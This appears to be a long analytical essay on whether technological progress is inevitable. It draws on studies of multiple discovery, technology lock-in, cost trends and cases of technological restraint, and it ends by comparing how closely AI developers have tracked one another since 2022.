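A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person was close to making. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, so looked for studies that counted both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, a rival would finish first about 2.5 per cent of the time. Structural biologists submit their models of proteins to a shared database before publication, and two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest a much lower rate, about 0.02 per cent.

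If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in the next twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. Most papers and patents would therefore have no replacement for a long time. But most of them don't matter much, and Clancy thinks important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for an important idea were 10 per cent, a figure he uses only as an illustration, the chance of nobody finding it in twenty years would fall to 12 per cent. He concludes that the major advances in science and technology are robust, while the smaller ones could have been different.

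He makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight, because few people are looking for them. General-purpose AI is a well-known and potentially very profitable goal, so by this reasoning many people would pursue it if the present leaders stopped. Far fewer people may have been looking for some of the methods it needs.

Brian Potter found a much higher rate for famous inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and found some kind of independent effort for 105 of them (55 per cent). For 72 (38 per cent), more than one effort worked or came close. The rate hardly varied between decades or kinds of technology.

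Potter's broader figure includes failed projects and workable descriptions, such as a transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 but probably never built, since the materials of his time weren't good enough. Potter left out apparent copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock began working on after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In less clear cases, he generally trusted historians who called the inventors independent. He found no rival for 85 inventions, though some rivals may have given up early or left no record.

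His count is hard to reconcile with *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, in which the legal scholar Mark Lemley claims that two or more teams invented "almost all" of hundreds of significant technologies at nearly the same time. Lemley drew on published surveys and histories. Howells and Katznelson objected on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011) that he hadn't checked whether the cases in two of his main sources were really inventions or really simultaneous. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that famous inventors still made incremental improvements at about the same time as lesser-known ones, which could be true even if "almost all" is too strong. Lemley also says that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment, which would make them hard to repeat on purpose.

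Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as making the same discovery if each independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. This is a loose test, because two different improvements could displace the same old method. Merton's model assumed that discoverers land on ideas at random, so with an average of one discoverer per idea, 37 per cent of ideas would get none and 26 per cent would get two or more. Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries had far more co-discoverers than would be expected by chance, which fits Clancy's view that researchers crowd around some problems and neglect others.

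A problem may go unsolved even when many people work on it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, admitted that we usually don't know how many people tried to make a discovery and failed. Suppose 300 people work on a problem and two solve it, so each had about a 1 in 150 chance. The chance that at least one of them would succeed was then 87 per cent. With only 30 people, it would have been 18 per cent. Merton used this kind of reasoning to warn governments against cutting "wasteful" duplication in research. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to delay an invention could reduce the number of people working on it.

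### Societies that developed apart

War sometimes cuts scientists off from each other, which gives a slightly better test of convergence. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that the two sides' topics moved further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for twenty years, until he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, Clancy doubts that Soviet research transformed American mathematics when it arrived. Perhaps the Americans already had the most important results.

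When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had lived apart from the Spaniards' for over ten thousand years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies had in common, including irrigated farms, cities on a grid, money, taxes and a monarch. They also list the number zero, which is weaker evidence because Europeans got it from India by way of the Arab world. Spain had also borrowed its alphabet, its crops and much of its metalworking. Because people within each region had traded and copied from one another for millennia, the comparison is between two huge regions and provides one pair of cases, not one for every society in them.

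People began farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. They all started as the last ice age was ending or afterwards, although *Homo sapiens* had by then existed for some 300,000 years. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and that competition between groups made farming almost compulsory once the climate improved. If they are right, the outcome depended heavily on the climate, which nobody controlled.

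The approximate dates below show how far apart two independent routes could be.

| | Near East | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent villages | 12,000 BC | 1800 BC |
| Domesticated crops | 8500 BC | 8000 BC |
| States | 3500 BC | 300 BC |
| Writing | 3300 BC | 900–500 BC |
| Bronze | 3000 BC | AD 1200 |

Archaeologists still argue about several of these dates, but the pattern is fairly secure. Both regions eventually had everything in the table, and in both, crops came long before states. But people in the Near East settled in villages before they domesticated crops, whereas people in Mexico grew domesticated plants for about six thousand years before they had permanent villages. Mexico had writing more than two thousand years later than the Near East, and bronze about four thousand years later. Knowledge of metalworking probably reached Mexico from South America, in which case Mexico did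 not develop everything in the table independently.

Societies didn't converge on everything. The Incas governed about ten million people with records kept on knotted cords, and without anything scholars generally accept as writing. A historian who correctly predicted that such a large state would keep records would still have been wrong to expect writing. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but didn't use carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. Most Aboriginal Australians still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering when the British arrived in 1788.

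Turchin and colleagues (2018) tested convergence more broadly with Seshat, a databank about past societies. They compared 414 societies from 30 regions over ten thousand years on nine measures, including population, territory, layers of government, writing and money. The single scale that best captured the differences between societies accounted for about three quarters of the variation. A society's population is therefore a good guide to whether it also had officials, written records and coins.

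This is the best quantitative evidence that societies grow complex in similar ways, but it has several weaknesses. Some of the nine measures are different ways of measuring size, so they were bound to rise together. Many of the 414 societies succeeded one another in the same place or copied their neighbours, so far fewer than 414 cases are independent. The researchers also had to estimate missing values. Another Seshat paper, on belief in moralising gods, was retracted in 2021 after critics showed that it had mostly treated missing evidence as evidence that the belief was absent.

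Shin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Seshat data and found that societies tended to grow to a certain size first, then improve their writing and money, and only afterwards grow much larger. This supports an approximate order, but societies can share a common scale without all moving up it in the same order, or at all. The nine measures don't include whether people could remove their rulers, so a republic and a tyranny could get the same score. The study therefore provides evidence about something like the capability endpoint, but almost none about the control outcome.

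### Trends that outlast designs

Some technologies improve so steadily that forecasters can extend the trend without knowing which design will come next. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he changed this to every two years. Nordhaus (2007) traced the cost of computation much further back, through hand calculation, mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Progress was slow until about the Second World War, then very fast through several complete changes of design. A forecaster in 1955 could have extended the new trend without knowing about microchips, but one in 1935 would have extended the earlier, slower trend and underestimated later progress.

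Whether the trend in computer chips continued also depends on how specifically someone describes it. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after 2005, but clock speeds, which had risen for decades, nearly stopped increasing. Chip companies also used Moore's law to plan their investments, so part of its regularity came from their efforts to keep to it.

Wright's law relates cost to total production, while Moore's law relates it to time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number built. If *X* is the total built so far, cost = *aX*^(−*w*), where *w* is about 0.32 for a 20 per cent fall. When production grows exponentially, *X* = *e*^(*gt*), and cost becomes *ae*^(−*wgt*), which falls by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. A smooth cost curve is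 therefore not enough to tell which law holds.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to speed up or delay a technology. If costs fall only with time, buying more won't make them fall faster. But if they follow Wright's law with a 20 per cent fall per doubling, after twenty years they will be at 11 per cent of their starting level if production doubles every two years, and at 33 per cent if it doubles every four. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) separated the two effects by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered weapons because it needed them and not because they had become cheap. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to time. Building more apparently sped up progress considerably, but some of it would have happened anyway.

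Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead such trends are reliable. For 53 technologies, they made forecasts using only the data available at past dates, then compared them with what happened. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is about σ²(τ + τ²/*m*), where σ is the typical size of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. The τ term comes from future shocks adding up, and the τ²/*m* term from estimating the drift with limited data.

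Suppose a technology gets about 10 per cent cheaper each year, with yearly shocks of about 15 per cent, and a forecaster has thirty years of data. The central forecast is that in twenty years the technology will cost about 14 per cent of what it does today. The formula gives roughly a two in three chance that the true figure will be between 6 and 32 per cent. A large fall in cost is a safe prediction, but the forecaster could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is about seven years of progress at this rate.

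The errors followed the predicted pattern fairly well, which makes this much stronger evidence than a few famous curves. However, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept only those with clear improvement. Costs sometimes rise even as an industry gains experience, as they did for building nuclear power stations in the United States. A cost forecast also doesn't predict how people will use a technology. Someone could have correctly predicted the 2020 price of computation decades earlier without foreseeing that developers would use it to train language models.

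### Jumps and long waits

A technology can also leap far ahead of its trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 37 trends for such leaps and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier weapons. Others were the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, and the telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which cut the time to send a message from over a week to minutes.

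The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the ten cases probably overstate how common jumps are. Many of the measures were also narrow. The *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years, by which time other ships had caught up. Its jump in size did little to change shipping, although the ship laid the Atlantic cable of 1866. The atomic bomb mattered far more, and the Soviet Union had one within four years. Large jumps are rare, so a trend is usually the best starting point for a forecast, but they happen often enough that a forecaster shouldn't rule one out.

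Long delays are easier to overlook, because an invention that nobody has thought of leaves no record. Potter tried to measure them in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length. He asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of 166 major inventions. Claude estimated that 90 per cent of them appeared no more than fifty years after they would have been straightforward to invent. But thirty could plausibly have come over a century earlier, and eight of those over a thousand years earlier.

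Medical inventions tended to be delayed longest, perhaps partly because trial and error was dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū blinded his wife while working out the dose for his general anaesthetic. In other cases, such as the safety pin, nobody seems to have had the idea. The delays have become much shorter. All sixty inventions made after 1900 came within fifty years of when they would have been straightforward, and three quarters came within ten.

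These dates are an AI model's guesses, as Potter says, and the model already had information on when people made each invention. The list also can't include useful things that nobody has invented yet, some of which may have been possible for centuries. Even so, the shorter waits fit what Clancy found about crowded problems, since far more people now do research for a living. These shorter waits are a reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive fairly soon after they become possible, as long as many people are free to work on them.

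The historical record supports predictions about what kinds of technology people will eventually have, and roughly in what order. It gives much less support to predictions of dates. Mexico's delay in developing writing looks modest on a chart covering ten thousand years, but it lasted about a hundred generations.

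## Historical evidence for lock-in, divergence and restraint

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while neighbouring Italy has none running. French trains can't run on most Spanish track because its rails are further apart. People on both sides of these borders know how to build the same things, but the differences have lasted for decades. Cases like these are the best historical evidence that the route a society takes can affect where it ends up.

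### How a small lead can become permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses one technology and keeps it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing the technology that more people already use.

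Suppose each person values their preferred technology, A or B, at 4 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. If A is 8 adopters ahead, its extra users add 4, which exactly cancels a newcomer's preference for B. Assume the newcomer still chooses B in that case. If A is 9 ahead, its extra users add 4.5, so everyone chooses A from then on. B wins in the same way if it gets 9 ahead. In general, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, a technology locks in once its lead exceeds the preference divided by the gain per adopter.

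Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count takes 81 tosses on average (9 × 9) to get nine ahead in either direction. One technology is certain to take over eventually, and each has an equal chance. The wait varies a lot, and about 6 per cent of these markets would still be undecided after 200 adopters. If the first three people happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds.

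The outcome is a coin toss only if the two technologies are evenly matched. If 55 per cent of people prefer A, it wins about 86 per cent of the time, and if 60 per cent do, about 97 per cent. So lock-in explains a surprising winner well only when neither option had much of an initial advantage. Arthur and Page disagree about whether this was true of cars, and no experiment can settle it. Page thinks petrol's advantage was so large that it would always have won. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, suggested that steam might have been the better choice if engineers had developed it as fully, and that petrol won through a small, temporary lead it gained between 1896 and 1898.

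The model also shows that a government that wants B to win would need a larger subsidy if it waited while A's lead grew. When A is 9 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it, but when A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 46.

Arthur's result depends on the assumptions that people can't delay their choice until they see which technology wins, that nobody owns either technology, and that each extra user keeps adding value. If the gains from extra users level off, as they might once engineers have learned most of what there is to learn, both technologies can survive indefinitely.

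In another version of the model, everyone can end up with the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after them. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often make this mistake. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. But this only works if somebody owns B and foresees how good it will become, which is hard with a new technology.

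### Keyboards, railways and reactors

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873, largely to stop his typewriter's keys from jamming. The economic historian Douglas Puffert describes how Paul David used it in a 1985 article to argue that historical events can determine which technology people use. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a layout designed for faster typing, but hardly anyone switched. David repeated a claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout would pay for itself within ten days.

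Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the claims for Dvorak's layout rested on dubious experiments. The studies they prefer put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, which wouldn't repay the cost of retraining. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, puts it at about 10 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that typewriter makers could have taught people to use other layouts, but they gave no evidence that the makers did. David's explanation of how QWERTY won is therefore still plausible, although the harm was much smaller than he suggested. Offices would have ended up with typewriters whichever layout had won.

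Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three forms of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, a better option was available and people knew this or could have found out, but they still didn't get it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common and doubt that anyone has found a real case of the third. This is a good objection to the idea that governments should often correct the market, but not to the idea that history decides outcomes, which is true in all three forms.

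Harmless lock-in can also matter a great deal to the competitors. In the 1970s and 1980s JVC's VHS video system beat Sony's Betamax, partly because early Betamax cassettes couldn't hold a whole American football game. Viewers could watch films at home either way, but Sony lost the market to JVC. Puffert complains that the three forms leave out who wins and who loses. A similar contest in AI might change the capability endpoint little but the control outcome a lot.

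Railways are a clearer case of lock-in than keyboards because nobody disputes where the standard came from. George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. Many railway engineers today would prefer a wider one, but not enough to justify the cost of rebuilding the track.

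The greater cost came from having several gauges at once. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, but companies soon agreed on one as long-distance traffic grew. Australia still has three. Spain has kept its wider track partly because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Where countries settled on a single gauge, it was always one of the earliest. It was therefore possible to correct the choice of gauge while networks were small, but much harder after they had grown.

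Britain's small coal wagons show that laws and ownership can also cause lock-in. They stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent, according to research that Puffert cites. Coal companies owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to carry them or pay compensation. No railway could save much until most of the small wagons were replaced. The lock-in lasted largely because of this divided ownership, and it ended when the government nationalised both industries and replaced the wagons.

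All these cases affected a technology's design but not its basic purpose. Nuclear reactors may be a more serious case. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate largely because developers adopted them early and invested heavily in improving them, even though experts considered other designs better. Engineers had adapted them from submarine reactors, and Cold War governments wanted to show quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

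No other reactor design has had as much money and experience behind it, so nobody knows whether another would have been better. If another design had been much cheaper or safer, more countries might have built reactors and kept them. The early choice of design would then have affected how much nuclear power the world has, which is closer to changing the outcome than the route.

Clancy gives a reason to expect most cases to be less serious. Accidents may decide which inventions get an early lead, but only a small share of possible inventions may be useful, and human inventors can survey the options much better than evolution can. If most alternatives are bad, the inventions that survive will do much the same job.

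### One technology in different societies

Two societies with the same invention may use it differently. In the 1040s a Chinese craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Germany. European printers had produced more than ten million books by 1500, on most estimates. Chinese printers mostly went on carving whole pages into blocks of wood until the nineteenth century.

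The writing systems explain much of this. A European printer needed perhaps a few hundred different pieces of type, while a Chinese printer needed several thousand. The imperial printers in Beijing carved about 250,000 pieces for a set of wooden type in the 1770s. Woodblocks were also cheap, and publishers could store them and print more copies as needed. China had plenty of books, so its printers had much less to gain from movable type than Europe's did.

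The political effects differed too. Printed pamphlets spread Martin Luther's ideas across a Germany divided among many rulers, some of whom protected him. In China, a single government examined candidates for office on a standard set of texts, and printing helped them study. Historians disagree about how much the press contributed to the Reformation, and this comparison can't separate its effects from those of the alphabet or of Europe's divided politics. But the comparison does show that knowing when an invention will appear isn't enough to predict its effects. The difference in technique lasted for centuries, but Chinese and European printers now use much the same machines.

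Electricity is a better test, because countries adopted the same equipment within a few decades of one another. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe study how electricity changed armies and navies. They call it a general-purpose technology, meaning that people keep improving it, use it in many industries, and need other inventions to get the most out of it. Factories, for example, gained most after engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. American industry didn't electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs.

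Armed forces were also slow to adopt electricity. Even the leading ones didn't use important electrical inventions widely until just before the First World War, and others took until the 1920s or later. Russia's navy pioneered radio jamming when it blocked Japanese signals in 1904. But until about 1930, Russia produced less electricity per person than Britain had in 1910, and Ding and Dafoe argue that this kept it from using electricity as fully as Britain did.

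They compare this with submarines, a much narrower technology. Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, so its problem with electricity probably wasn't just a backward navy or a lack of interest in new weapons. For electricity, Russia needed power stations, factories and trained electricians, which it couldn't get by copying one machine. The comparison is sensible, but it rests mainly on two countries and two technologies, and military effectiveness is hard to measure.

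Dafoe argues that competition forces countries to adopt powerful technologies. Even if it forces every country to buy generators, some will get much more out of them than others. Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies can widen the gaps between armies if the strongest armies also have the strongest industries behind them. Other scholars expect these technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gaps.

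People also misjudged how electricity would change war. Between the 1880s and 1911, magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy armies and set off ammunition from a distance. The real changes came from searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming of ships' guns, and from factories that could make more weapons. A general forecast that electricity would transform war would have been right, but preparing for death rays would have wasted money.

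### Technologies that people delayed or declined

The harder test of inevitability is whether people have ever turned down a technology they could have had. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This excludes inventions that people dropped because they didn't work or didn't pay, though it is often hard to tell why people dropped an invention.

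The table compares four technologies that people have held back from with nuclear weapons, which several countries built.

| Technology | Substitutes | Advantage forgone | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, where countries reject it | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, or up to ten times as much | Nearly 40 years in Italy |
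| Human cloning | Other fertility treatments | Small | About 30 years |
| Supersonic airliners | Ordinary jets | A few hours on a long flight | Since 2003 |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Doubtful for most armies | About 50 years, with serious cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | A nuclear-armed ally, for some countries | Very large | Never worldwide, but most countries have none |

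AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is the source of the figures for nuclear power, which count money as well as the deaths from air pollution that reactors would have prevented. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last of them in 2023.

Cost is the main rival explanation. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost nearly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Companies have little incentive to build at that price, so declining to build takes little restraint. But the price is partly a result of restraint. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* claims that safety rules made American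 reactors ten times as expensive to build. It adds that when countries stopped building many reactors, engineers stopped learning how to build them cheaply. This is Arthur's mechanism in reverse, because a technology that few people adopt improves slowly and stays unattractive.

Substitutes made it much easier to hold back from nuclear power. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that American nuclear output has stayed flat since 2000, while output from natural gas has more than tripled. Restraint may weaken as demand for electricity grows. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the American nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that loosening the rules to supply power for AI could lead governments to accept greater exposure to radiation. Restraint has changed the amount of nuclear power in several countries, perhaps for good,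 but any of them could still decide to build reactors.

Restraint over human cloning has so far been nearly complete. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born. Many countries ban it. The method is also unreliable, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and people who want children have other ways to have them. If restraint lasts, people will have changed the outcome itself, but this is weak evidence about technologies that bring quick wealth or power. In the related case of editing embryos' genes, one person's decision was enough to break restraint. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet, and he later went to prison.

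Supersonic airliners failed to last mostly because of cost. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time, but it used a great deal of fuel and few people could afford a ticket. Concern about noise and the environment also contributed. The United States Congress stopped paying for an American version in 1971, and two years later the country banned civil supersonic flight over land. President Trump ordered an end to that ban in 2025, and at least one company is developing a new supersonic airliner. If it succeeds, people will only have delayed supersonic air travel.

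The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975, six years after the United States gave up its own. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since the Second World War. They act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and the strongest countries had nuclear weapons instead. The treaty may have changed how countries fight, but it didn't prevent the weapons from existing. The Soviet programme also shows that a ban can appear to hold for years while a major power ignores it.

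AI Impacts found the largest sums at stake in geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments. But most of the damage from warming is still to come, so governments haven't yet faced the strongest temptation to use geoengineering.

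In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Companies developed the vaccines anyway, so restraint delayed the technology but did not prevent it. The delay still mattered a great deal. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that going without the trials led to 100,000 to a million deaths, though the group elsewhere says only "many thousands".

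AI Impacts gives a plausible reason why regulators can resist such large benefits. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing something useful. AI Impacts also admits the main weakness in its cases, which is that the benefits were spread across society. Selling a vaccine a month earlier, for example, might have saved many lives without earning the drug company much more money. Any one company or government was therefore less tempted than the total benefits suggest.

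### Nuclear weapons and the problem of counting

Nuclear weapons give their owners a large advantage, and at least ten countries have built them. But the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made. Some of the other countries that gave up their programmes could rely on American protection as a kind of substitute.

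Restraint looks common across nuclear weapons programmes, but it did not prevent the invention of the bomb. If 35 countries each had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping before they built one, the chance that all of them would stop would be about four in a million. Restraint by most countries has greatly reduced the number of nuclear powers, and so perhaps the danger of war. It has affected who holds nuclear weapons, and the matching question for AI, who holds the power, would come under the control outcome.

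Maas gives a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though he says many need more study. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, and a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks we underestimate how often restraint happens, because few people hear about the weapons that countries didn't build. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

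The bias can also run the other way. A list of abandoned projects will include many that were bad ideas, and leaders who cancel an expensive failure may say they did so on principle. Teller's bomb would have added little to the power of a country that could already destroy any city. Maas accepts that cost and technical doubts explain some of his cases, but says treaties, public pressure and concern about risk seem to have been decisive in a few. Only those few count against inevitability, and none involved giving up something as useful as AI that could do most jobs.

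Maas also says that some conditions that made restraint easier in the past are weaker for AI. Governments found it easier to drop a project when it would take many years, earn nothing along the way, and belong to a single institution. AI companies can sell each new system while they work on the next, and several of them are competing.

AI Impacts adds two practical difficulties. First, inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a powerful AI system from one that is updating a search engine. Second, people who worry about reactors can expect ten to be about ten times as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents nine out of ten removes most of the danger, but if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that prevented nine out of ten would still fail.

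## Evidence from the AI industry since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies have been trying to build much the same kind of AI. Outsiders can compare the results, which makes the industry a rough natural experiment. If different developers keep reaching the same abilities at about the same time, AI's progress doesn't depend on any one of them. But the developers aren't isolated from one another, as they would be in a fair experiment. They buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

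### How closely developers follow one another

Epoch AI combines scores from more than fifty benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 more models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for a hundred days.

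Many of these changes were smaller than they sound, because a company often overtook its own earlier model. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the lead passed from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI lost or gained it each time. Some margins were also tiny. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by 0.3 points, although each score was uncertain by several points. Two editions of the index differ on whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. The record is better described as one company usually holding a slight lead over two or three others than as a series of upsets.

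Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, show how quickly a wider group can follow the leaders. Epoch AI first found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. The test favours open models, because one counts as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, and at 14 points a year the leaders would take about seven months to gain that much, which also supports the longer estimate.

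Other comparisons mostly give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities and by about seven months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The true lags may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

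A six-month lead could be small or decisive, depending on the speed of take-off. Suppose software efficiency doubles in three months, and each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, as in the fastest case in the table of take-off speeds. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, a rival six months behind on the same path will be about five doublings behind, with software over thirty times less efficient. If every doubling took three months, the rival's software would be only four times less efficient. A six-month lag could therefore matter a great deal for who controls AI, even though it hardly affects what AI can eventually do.

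### What the companies share

Five companies that reach the same result count as five pieces of evidence only if they worked independently. Statisticians often adjust for a lack of independence with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between them. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, five companies provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

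Most leading developers train on Nvidia's chips, and nearly all of them build on the transformer design that Google published in 2017. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Drago thinks AI depends unusually heavily on a few talented people. Drago says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after being refused, reportedly raised its offer by half. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this.

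A rival also learns something just from seeing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning, but everyone could see the results. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, whereas an open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's speed shows how easily others could follow OpenAI, but it doesn't tell us how soon they would have tried the method if OpenAI hadn't done it first.

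OpenAI's release of ChatGPT may be part of the reason there are now so many closely matched AI companies. Drago traces the investment boom to that decision, and says most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed.

The shortest gaps between rival models are better evidence of parallel work than the half-year gaps. Planning, training and testing a leading model usually takes many months, so a company that overtakes its rival within seven weeks almost certainly started before it saw the rival's model. These short gaps make it likely that if any one leading company had closed in 2025, the others would soon have reached the same abilities. They don't show that the world would have had such AI by 2025 if OpenAI had never existed.

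### Did GPT-4 arrive as soon as it could?

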